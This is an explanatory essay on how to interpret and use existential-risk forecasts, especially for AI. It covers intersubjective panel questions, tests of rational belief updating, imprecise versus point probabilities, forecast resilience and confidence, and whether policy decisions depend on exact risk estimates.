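The XPT measured how well participants predicted each other's views. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If predicting other people is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

A simpler explanation is that people assume others think roughly as they do. If the median estimate is 1%, someone who believes 0.5% will guess 0.5% and miss by half a percentage point, while someone who believes 20% will miss by 19 points. The person with the low estimate will look much better at understanding others without knowing any more about them or about extinction. This fits the finding that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. If most people in the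 tournament had thought extinction was likely, the same assumption would have made the worried participants look perceptive.

Some evidence connects agreement with accuracy. Lehmann describes a 2023 study that scored forecasters in two past tournaments by combining their results on resolved questions with proxy scores on the rest. This method identified the most accurate forecasters earlier than their results alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But the proxy scores worked very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and all the questions in both tournaments eventually resolved. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with long-run risk estimates.

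### When 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

Intersubjective questions can also confuse the people who answer them and the people who report the results. In 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It then asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match.

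titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a share of a panel is not a probability of rapid progress. A footnote in the original report had described the question in yet another way, as asking for the *probability* that panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Imagine an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't, the expert still sees a 20% chance that the panel will choose it by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

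0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361.

So an expert who believes 23% should answer 36%.

The panelists actually had to predict what share of people would choose each answer. In titotal's example, 49 of a panel's 57 members will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 will if it is slow. The institute scored answers by squared error, so an expert's best answer is the average of 49 and 13, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each case is. This is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel (titotal gives 35%), although the expert expects the true number to be either much higher or much lower.

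Working backwards from the published figure to an expert's own belief is even harder. If an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, an answer of 23% implies that the expert gives rapid progress a probability of only 4%. If the expert expects 90% and 10%, the same answer implies 16%. Readers don't know what each expert assumed about the panel, or whether the experts did any such calculation. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread the question, which took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios. titotal suspects that many others also gave their own probability of rapid progress instead.

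The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, the institute will be able to count the panel's answers and score the predictions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that the question is useful even if one panelist would call any future "rapid", because that panelist's prediction of what his peers will say may be more informative than his own verdict. Karger also said that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't undermine the rest of the report.

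The defence is a reason for the institute to want a question it can score, but the answer still mixes a belief about progress with a belief about the panel. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will recognise it if it happens, or they may think that the panel will answer at random whatever happens. titotal recommends asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, and asking separate questions about the panel that the institute can score. The institute could never score the direct answer, but readers would know which event the probability referred to.

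## Do frequent updates reflect evidence or noise?

We can check forecasters before any question resolves by scoring them against each other. We can also compare a forecaster's latest estimate with their earlier ones, since a rational person's estimates can change over time only in certain ways.

### What a one-point change implies

Suppose a researcher raises their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 10% to 11%. This multiplies the odds by about 1.11, so the evidence for the change must be about 1.11 times as likely if extinction will happen by 2100 as if it won't.

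Evidence weak enough to justify a one-point update is hard to recognise. For example, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might learn that an AI company has decided to skip a safety test. Moving to 11% would be right if the company had a 55.6% chance of skipping the test in a world heading for extinction and a 50% chance in any other world. Few people could defend 55.6% over 52% or 60%. By the same figures, the researcher should have moved down to 9% if the company had run the test. Someone who adds a point for every piece of bad news, but never subtracts one when bad news fails to arrive, will drift upwards even if the evidence as a whole doesn't justify it.

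The two possible new estimates, 11% and 9%, average to the old one, 10%, as the law of total probability requires. A researcher who estimates 10% now but expects, on average, to estimate 15% next year should already estimate 15%.

A rational forecaster may still know which way their estimate will probably move. The researcher may see an 80% chance of reassuring news that lowers the estimate to 8%, and a 20% chance of alarming news that raises it to 18%. The average weighted by probability is 10%, but the estimate will usually fall. A run of small changes in the same direction is therefore only weak evidence that someone is updating badly.

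The passing of time can have the same effect. If the researcher thinks the risk is equal in each of the 74 years to the end of 2100, one year without a catastrophe lowers the estimate from 10% to about 9.87%. After ten such years it is 8.7%. Someone who still says 10% by then has either found evidence that the risk is higher or failed to account for the years that have passed.

### A test that needs no outcome

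The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a statistical test. They measure how much a person's estimate p moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line. If p′ is the next estimate, its average is p, so

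E[(p′−p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1−p) − E[p′(1−p′)].

A researcher whose estimate is 10% expects an 80% chance of moving to 8% and a 20% chance of moving to 18%. The squared change is 0.02² = 0.0004 in the first case and 0.08² = 0.0064 in the second, which averages to 0.0016 when weighted by probability. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), starts at 0.09 and falls on average to 0.0884, also a difference of 0.0016.

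Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so someone who starts at 10% has an expected total movement of at most 0.09, however much they eventually learn. (Even if we count only the cases where humanity survives, the average can't exceed 0.09/0.9 = 0.10.) Suppose the researcher says 10% one month and 15% the next, and keeps alternating for four years. The squares of the 48 changes add up to 48 × 0.05² = 0.12. That is more than the maximum expected movement for the whole period to 2100, even though the researcher is back at 10% and no more certain than before.

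One record like this proves little, because 0.09 is only an average and a rational person may encounter several surprises in a row. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than 1.64 in total. They derived this cutoff from worst cases and expect the true one to be lower. The researcher would need almost 55 years to reach 1.64 at this pace.

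The order of the changes can be more revealing than their total. However the news arrives, a rational person whose estimate is 10% has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 15% (10/15), and one whose estimate is 15% has at most a 94% chance of ever returning to 10% (85/90). The chance of making that round trip seven times is below 4%, so 14 months of switching between the two figures every month would look suspicious. Rounding could be an innocent explanation, since someone who rounds to multiples of five and whose real belief hovers around 12.5% will switch between 10% and 15% on trivial news. Most public records consist of two or three numbers from interviews, which is far too few to test either the order or the total.

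Luck tends to average out across many people's records, so analysts can compare average movement with the average fall in uncertainty over the same period, without waiting for any outcome. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Twenty-five people changing their estimates by five points every month for four years would reach that total. With one-point changes, it would take 625 people. But they would all be forecasting the same event and following the same news, so their records would not be independent. If everyone moved a lot, they may have overreacted, or those four years may have brought many surprises.

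A forecaster can also pass the test without knowing anything. If someone says 14% every month, the movement in their estimates and the fall in their uncertainty are both zero, so the two match.

Monthly changes of one percentage point are not too large to reflect evidence. If an estimate of extinction risk started at 10%, and evidence arrived evenly over the 888 months to the end of 2100 and settled the question by then, the typical monthly change would be about one point (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 888) ≈ 0.01). Whether the changes last is a better test for noise than their size. Over four years, monthly one-point changes that reflected evidence would typically move an estimate about seven points from where it began, whereas random errors around an unchanging belief would leave it within a point or two.

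### How accurate forecasters update

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 events. The forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, or 32% more excluding the final jump to the known answer. People who moved too much in the first half of the year also tended to do so in the second half. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points near the middle of the scale, and Augenblick and Rabin consider errors that large implausible.

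So even practised forecasters changed their estimates too much, but some overreacted much less than others. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone, on 481 questions that typically stayed open for about three months. They grouped the forecasters by the frequency and size of their changes, then measured their accuracy on a separate set of questions. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2 instead of the usual 0 to 1. Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher for discrimination.

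| Typical changes | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts were the most accurate by every measure. Those who made small changes also came closest to passing Augenblick and Rabin's test, with an average excess movement of 0.006 per question, compared with 0.074 for those who made large ones.

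The size and frequency of changes seem to matter for different reasons. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others, but they followed the news more closely, and their forecasts improved as a question went on.

Simply making smaller updates would not make forecasters more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's updates by up to 30% in a simulation, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20–30% made the forecasts 0.3% better.

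The tournament's forecasters moved too much overall, yet they would have gained from larger changes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The forecasters may have done the same, moving too much on minor news and too little on decisive news, which would explain both results. Most evidence about extinction is weak, so people who forecast it are probably more at risk of overreacting.

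### Why this may not apply to extinction

The study can't show whether one-point changes to existential risk estimates, such as from 10% to 11%, reflect evidence, because the changes it counted as small were much larger. The dividing line between small and large was 19 percentage points, and even superforecasters in the tournament changed their forecasts by an average of 11 points at a time.

The forecasters could also see their scores and rankings throughout each season, and could learn from a resolved question that they had taken some news too seriously. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the project's forecasters became more confident at about the same rate as they became more accurate. They contrast this with an earlier long-term study of political experts, who were persistently overconfident,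 and suggest that the most important reason for the difference may have been the experts' lack of timely and unambiguous feedback. Existential risk forecasters are more like those experts, because they get no such feedback on their long-run estimates.

The link between small updates and accuracy was also strongest on questions with a deadline that passed without any change. On the other questions it was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though fewer forecasters had enough data for that comparison. Forecasters who barely change their estimates will look accurate whenever nothing happens, and an extinction forecast can only be scored if extinction hasn't happened.

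### Changes in published estimates

A published estimate can change because of new evidence, but also because the survey had different respondents or because the number now refers to something else.

LEAP allows the cleanest comparison because the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

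AI had advanced a great deal in those nine months, so the increase probably reflects evidence, though the averages don't show which developments persuaded people. Individual answers were much noisier. About 15% of participants (roughly 40 people) went up by more than one level, and 11% (29 people) went down by more than one. Chance could easily produce that split, so a single panelist's change is a poor guide to what has happened in AI, even if the change in the mean is a good one.

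The question was about the size of AI's impact, good or bad, not about extinction. Panelists in the same wave also forecast when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert's answer was 2050. Neither that forecast nor the catastrophe estimates from the panel's next wave will show a trend unless the institute repeats the questions.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 in AI researchers' forecasts for tasks is harder to interpret. The questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the respondents have changed. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two publication venues, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six. Researchers had plenty of new evidence to consider, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the surveys. But the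 change in respondents may also account for part of the shift. Ruling that out would require comparing only researchers from the two original venues.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys. Many people argue that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. If they are right, the estimate should have gone up. Perhaps the researchers disagreed, or their preference for round numbers hid a modest rise in concern.

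Individuals' estimates can change without any new evidence. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether his earlier estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe had changed. Hinton replied that it hadn't really, and then gave a figure of 10% to 20%. Some news reports presented this as an increase. Hinton has also given a figure above 50%, explaining that this was a personal view and that the lower figures took account of less worried colleagues. These figures would show large swings if listed by date, although Hinton reported almost no change of mind.

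Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk at 5% in April 2021, using a six-premise argument, and added a note in May 2022 that put it above 10%. This was a real change, because the event and the deadline stayed the same while the odds more than doubled. But the note did not give new probabilities for the six premises, so readers can't tell which of them had become more likely. If all six had the same probability, raising each from 61% to just over 68% would be enough to produce the new estimate.

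People can also change their minds by thinking harder about what they already know. Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about extinction from AI. After agreeing to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, he decided to think seriously about extinction from AI, partly because many very intelligent people disagreed with him on a subject he had thought much less about. An invitation like this can prompt someone to examine the evidence properly, even though it is not itself evidence about AI. Augenblick and Rabin's rule doesn't allow for this, because it describes ideal reasoners who have already drawn every conclusion from the facts they have.

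A change in a forecast is much easier to judge when forecasters give a reason for it. For example, the concerned group in the *Roots of Disagreement* project lowered its estimate from 25% to 20%, and three of its participants cited the political response to AI. A drop of that size would be right if the evidence were 1.33 times as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is. Readers can decide whether the political response in 2023 was that reassuring, and anyone who thinks governments have since lost interest knows to raise the 20%.

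## Should an uncertain forecaster give a range instead of a point?

A forecaster who moves from 25% to 20% may never have felt sure of either number, and "between 10% and 40%" might have been a more honest answer both times. Some philosophers argue that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### When the evidence doesn't pick out a number

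Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the view that an uncertain forecaster should give a range, but offers an example in its favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing seems to favour 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a faster brain wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Other philosophers have made the same point about the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

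The philosopher James Joyce holds that the right response to such evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". On this account, a person's belief is the set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee of members with precise opinions. Suppose the members of a researcher's committee give probabilities from 1% to 20% for extinction by 2100. The researcher then thinks extinction is less likely than a coin landing heads, because every member agrees on that, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a double six (2.8%), because the members disagree.

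Joyce's main argument compares two coins. You have seen the first land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the second. You might give heads a 50% chance for both, because the evidence favors neither heads nor tails, but you have far more evidence about the first. A set of probabilities can represent this difference by containing only 50% for the first coin and everything from 0% to 100% for the second.

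Using a range can also make it hard to learn from evidence. Evidence that doubles the odds of extinction moves the researcher's range from 1–20% to 2–33%, which is just as wide in log odds. A forecaster who starts with the full range from 0% to 100% will still have it after any amount of evidence short of proof, so complete ignorance is a poor starting point even for forecasters who prefer ranges.

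### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga's objection is about what people with ranges would do. Someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know in advance that both bets are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion of H won't change between the bets. If your probability for H is p, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars. You should take A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them.

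If your probability is instead the range from 10% to 80%, Bet A's expected value runs from $12.50 at 10% to −$5 at 80%, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in your range and a negative one at others, so it seems reasonable to refuse either. But if you refuse both, you get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

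He also rejects three ways to avoid the problem. One is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. But if your evidence can't justify believing H to exactly 45%, it is odd that it could justify paying up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Another is to let your range narrow to 60–80% when you refuse Bet A, so that you would then accept Bet B. By the same logic, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain. The third is to refuse A while planning to accept B. But when B arrives, it offers the same payoffs as it would if A had never existed, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan.

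Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that someone who knows about both bets should consider the second when deciding on the first. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument then fails against at least one decision rule. Under this rule, you choose the option with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum expected value across your range. If you have taken A, taking B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with a worst case of −$5, so you will take B. If you have refused A, the worst case for B is −$7.50, so you will refuse B too and get nothing. You can foresee both outcomes when deciding on A, so you take both bets.

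Judging a bet by the worst case in your range has an awkward consequence, because it means you should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose a friend picks a claim you know nothing about. On a fair coin, the friend writes either the claim or its opposite on the heads side, whichever is true, and the other on the tails side, then hides the markings and tosses the coin. Before you look, heads has a 50% chance, and a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth 50 cents. If you look and see the claim, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The worst case is now a $10 loss, and you refuse the bet. You would also refuse it if you saw the opposite, so you should pay up to 50 cents not to look.

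Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend even rules that allow you to refuse both bets. The encyclopedia adds that ranges could still describe belief accurately even if there were no good rules for making decisions with them. People who can't rank two very different goods have similar trouble with sequences of choices, and we don't conclude that all goods must be comparable.

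Elga's argument therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster with thin evidence must have a precise probability, but it does show a practical weakness of ranges. If a researcher gives only "1% to 20%" and the two ends recommend different actions, readers need a further rule to decide what to do, and many will pick a number from the range themselves. Organisers also can't pay forecasters for honest ranges as they can for honest points, because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof of this result.

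### Saying how easily the number would move

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes giving the point estimate in full and stating separately how *resilient* it is. An estimate is resilient if new evidence would change it only a little.

The two coins show how this works. If you start out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely, and then see h heads in n tosses, your probability of heads on the next toss should be

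(h + 1)/(n + 2).

After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, and one more head raises it only to 50.5%. For a coin you have never seen tossed, it is also 50%, but a single head raises it to 66.7%. So someone with precise probabilities can represent the difference between the coins by the resilience of each probability, meaning how little new evidence changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that resilience doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin. That objection matters for a theory of rational choice, but a forecaster who only wants to tell readers how firm an estimate is doesn't need to justify that preference.

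In one of Lewis's examples, someone gives an estimate of 0.37 and expects that an hour's thought would either double or halve it. Today's estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones, so it must have a one in three chance of rising to 0.74 and a two in three chance of falling to 0.185.

Lewis also imagines someone who gives a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan and expects five more hours of work to change that by six percentage points. Rounding to 10% to seem more modest would cut the estimate by a sixth, and the error would carry over into any later calculation, such as the value of famine prevention. Readers also still wouldn't know whether the forecaster could be wrong by one point or by twenty.

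One drawback of an exact number is that people may take it as a sign of expertise. Someone who hears "12.4%" in conversation will probably assume the speaker has studied the question, and anyone who repeats the figure can easily leave out any qualification that came with it.

Even for extinction risk, forecasters can check a claim about how resilient their estimate is by doing more research and seeing how far the estimate moves. However, a stable estimate may still be inaccurate.

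### How a spread turns into a point

Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI risk and trusts them equally. One implies a 0.1% chance of extinction and the other 10%. The overall probability is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models, one implying a 0.1% risk and the other 10%, and reports the average, 5.05%. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Giving the lower model 60% of the weight would change the answer to 4.06%, and raising the higher model's estimate to 12% would change it to 6.05%. The forecaster probably can't rule out either change, so the final 5 in 5.05% gives readers almost no information about the risk. Keeping that digit during the calculation and rounding at the end is still sensible. Readers also need to know about the two models, since neither implies a risk near 5%.

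Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related problem in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Proper scoring rules assume that a forecaster's true belief is a single number. If it is a wide range, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, but people may think of their "true belief" as closer to the median. The two can be far apart for small probabilities. The table shows both for a forecaster whose belief is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that 0.1–1% gets as much weight as 1–10%.

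| Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% to 10% | 0.32% | 1.4% |
| 0.001% to 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Lowering the bottom of the range a hundredfold cuts the median by a factor of ten but only halves the mean, because the mean depends mostly on the highest values. Two people who report 1% could therefore have quite different beliefs if one is giving a median and the other a mean.

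The mean is the right number for anyone who wants the probability of the event, for the same reason that 5.05% was right for the two models. The scoring rules don't reward reporting a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they argue that forecasters should report the higher end of their range because the logarithmic score drops so sharply when someone dismisses an event that then happens. The forecaster with two models expects a logarithmic score of −0.200 for reporting 5.05%, −0.216 for 10% and −0.242 for 1%. In this case, guessing too high lowers the expected score less than guessing too low, but the mean still does best.

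### Three parts of confidence

A range such as "0.1% to 10%" could mean that the forecaster has little evidence, that reasonable people disagree, or that the forecaster expects to change their mind. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, treat these as separate parts of the confidence that an analyst has in a probability:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how little the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed before looking at the case.
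- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely the analyst thinks sensible estimates could vary. Confidence is higher when this range is narrow.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with the time and resources available. Confidence is higher when the expected change is small.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows how one element of uncertainty can change without the others. One CIA official put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. In autumn 2010 President Obama asked for more information. By the following spring, nobody had conclusively identified the occupants, but officials had run out of ways to learn more. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed was responsiveness, meaning how much new information might shift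 the estimate, and that this led Obama to order the raid.

They also tested whether people pay attention to these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' answers. On a seven-point scale, support for delaying averaged 4.3 when the imaginary analysts agreed with each other and didn't expect to change their minds. It averaged 5.0 when the analysts disagreed, and above 5 whenever they thought further investigation could change their assessment. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, and the differences between ratings varied consistently from question to question.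 So people can tell the parts apart and respond to them, though the experiments don't show that they make better decisions as a result.

These distinctions help to compare equal estimates from very different fields. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Larger asteroids strike less often, so there is some size of asteroid that also has a 3% chance of hitting the Earth by then. (It would be far too small to threaten humanity, but the comparison is about the two probabilities, not the damage.)

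The asteroid estimate is based on thousands of observed impacts, so people who analyse the same record should get similar answers. The AI estimate is based mostly on arguments, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI forecasts have weak evidence behind them and that forecasters disagree widely.

The AI estimate may do better than the asteroid one on responsiveness to new evidence. If astronomers could find every asteroid of that size and calculate its path, the asteroid estimate would have a 97% chance of falling close to zero and a 3% chance of rising close to 100%. No study possible this year would tell us nearly as much about AI, and months of debate in the XPT changed few minds. The 3% for AI is therefore fairly stable in the short run, but only because so little decisive evidence is available. Over ten years, developments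 in AI could change it a great deal.

A forecaster can report all of this and still give a point estimate: "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, based mostly on arguments rather than data. Reasonable people could say anything from 0.25% to 12%, and another month of study would probably change my estimate by less than a percentage point."

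## Do decisions depend on the exact number?

A government that hears this statement has to decide what to do about a risk that might be 0.25%, 3% or 12%. All three numbers lead to the same decision for some measures but not for others.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of extinction if the government does nothing new, r the share of that risk that a measure would remove, L the loss if humanity goes extinct, and C the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the probability of extinction by p × r, so it is worth its cost if

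p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives a threshold for p:

p > C / (r × L).

As an illustration, valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million makes L $8 quadrillion. If the measure costs $10 billion and removes 10% of the risk, it is worth its cost when p is above about 1 in 80,000. Its expected benefit is $40 trillion if p is 5% and $48 trillion if p is 6%. Both are thousands of times the cost, so the government doesn't need to know which estimate is right.

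A measure that costs $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, has a threshold of 12.5%. Its expected benefit is $80 trillion at 10% and $120 trillion at 15%, so it is worth its cost only at the higher estimate. Even the difference between 12% and 14% would change the decision.

The table applies the same assumptions to four estimates from earlier sections. The 0.12% and 20% come from the sceptical and concerned groups in the *Roots of Disagreement* project, and the 0.38% and 3% from the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. (The first two cover any existential catastrophe, which I treat here as equal in cost to extinction.)

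| Cost | Threshold | 0.12% | 0.38% | 3% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00125% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | no | no | yes | yes |
| $100 trillion | 12.5% | no | no | no | yes |

All four groups should support the cheapest programme but disagree about the others. If the costs of a government's options were spread evenly across these four orders of magnitude, raising its risk estimate from 5% to 6% would change its decision on about 2% of the options, while raising it from 0.38% to 3% would change its decision on about 22%.

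Mistakes near a threshold also lose relatively little, because the costs and benefits almost balance there. If the right probability is 14% and the government uses 12%, it will reject the $100 trillion measure and give up a net benefit of $12 trillion, which is a huge sum but only 12% of the measure's cost.

### What the formula leaves out

The government also needs to know r, which for AI is probably even harder to estimate than p. If the $10 billion programme removes only 0.01% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold rises from 1 in 80,000 to 1.25%, and the superforecasters and experts no longer agree about the programme. A measure could also increase the risk, in which case r is negative and a higher p is a stronger reason not to adopt it.

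Only the product of p and r matters. A project that cuts the risk from 10% to 1% and one that cuts it from 99% to 90% both remove nine percentage points, so by this formula they are equally valuable. Someone who could estimate that reduction directly wouldn't need to know p.

An accurate forecast can also leave out what a decision maker most needs to know. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could know that the risk from AI is exactly 10% and still not know which measures would reduce it.

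Published estimates often don't match the p in the formula, which is the risk *without* the measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20% without strict safety rules and 2% with them, and is 90% sure that governments will adopt the rules. The forecaster's overall estimate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

A government that used the 3.8% estimate to decide whether to adopt the rules would undervalue them by a factor of more than five. If it then decided against them because the risk seemed low, the risk would be 20%.

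A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same point about asteroids. People would probably try to deflect a large one, which lowers the chance of disaster, but that is no reason to stop preparing. The commenter thinks the problem is worse for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can say what "no mitigation" would mean. But a forecaster can state which policies an estimate assumes, such as "if governments add no rules to those they have today", so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

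The value of L is also open to dispute. If the government also counts people who might live in the future, and they could outnumber people alive today a million to one, the threshold for the $100 trillion measure falls from 12.5% to about 1 in 8 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. With a large enough L, almost any measure against extinction is worth its cost under the formula, however unlikely extinction is.

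Some people avoid this conclusion by ignoring probabilities below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, they would reject the $10 billion programme at 1 in 50,000, even though it passes the formula's test. Many people who worry about AI reply that they don't need arguments about tiny chances, because they think the probability is well above 1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1% risk to billions of living people has drastic implications. By the formula, a measure that eliminated that risk would be worth $80 trillion, which could justify stopping AI development altogether. They think it would be very unwise to base such a decision on numbers that have no method behind them.

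### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object, in part, that the AI estimates rest neither on similar past events nor on a theory. Others have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely we are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Their example of deduction is a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes can do this because he has worked out that the suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands the future of AI well enough to work out its risks in this way.

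Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, especially if some people bear much more of the burden than others. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation, since nobody else has to bet. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. They don't think a government can justify such a sacrifice with a number that its own forecasters can't explain.

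Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers help people communicate. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. They would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then interpret those numbers as vague fears again.

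They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments, and they don't object to research on existential risk forecasts. For policy on existential risk, they recommend measures that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably *increase* existential risk.

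Their argument is strongest against expensive or restrictive measures. A government would have to convince citizens that the risk is above 12.5% to justify the $100 trillion measure, and many reasonable people would disagree. For the $10 billion programme, it would only have to show that the risk is above 1 in 80,000. It could do that with arguments far too weak to support any particular number, though it would still need good reason to think the programme would work.

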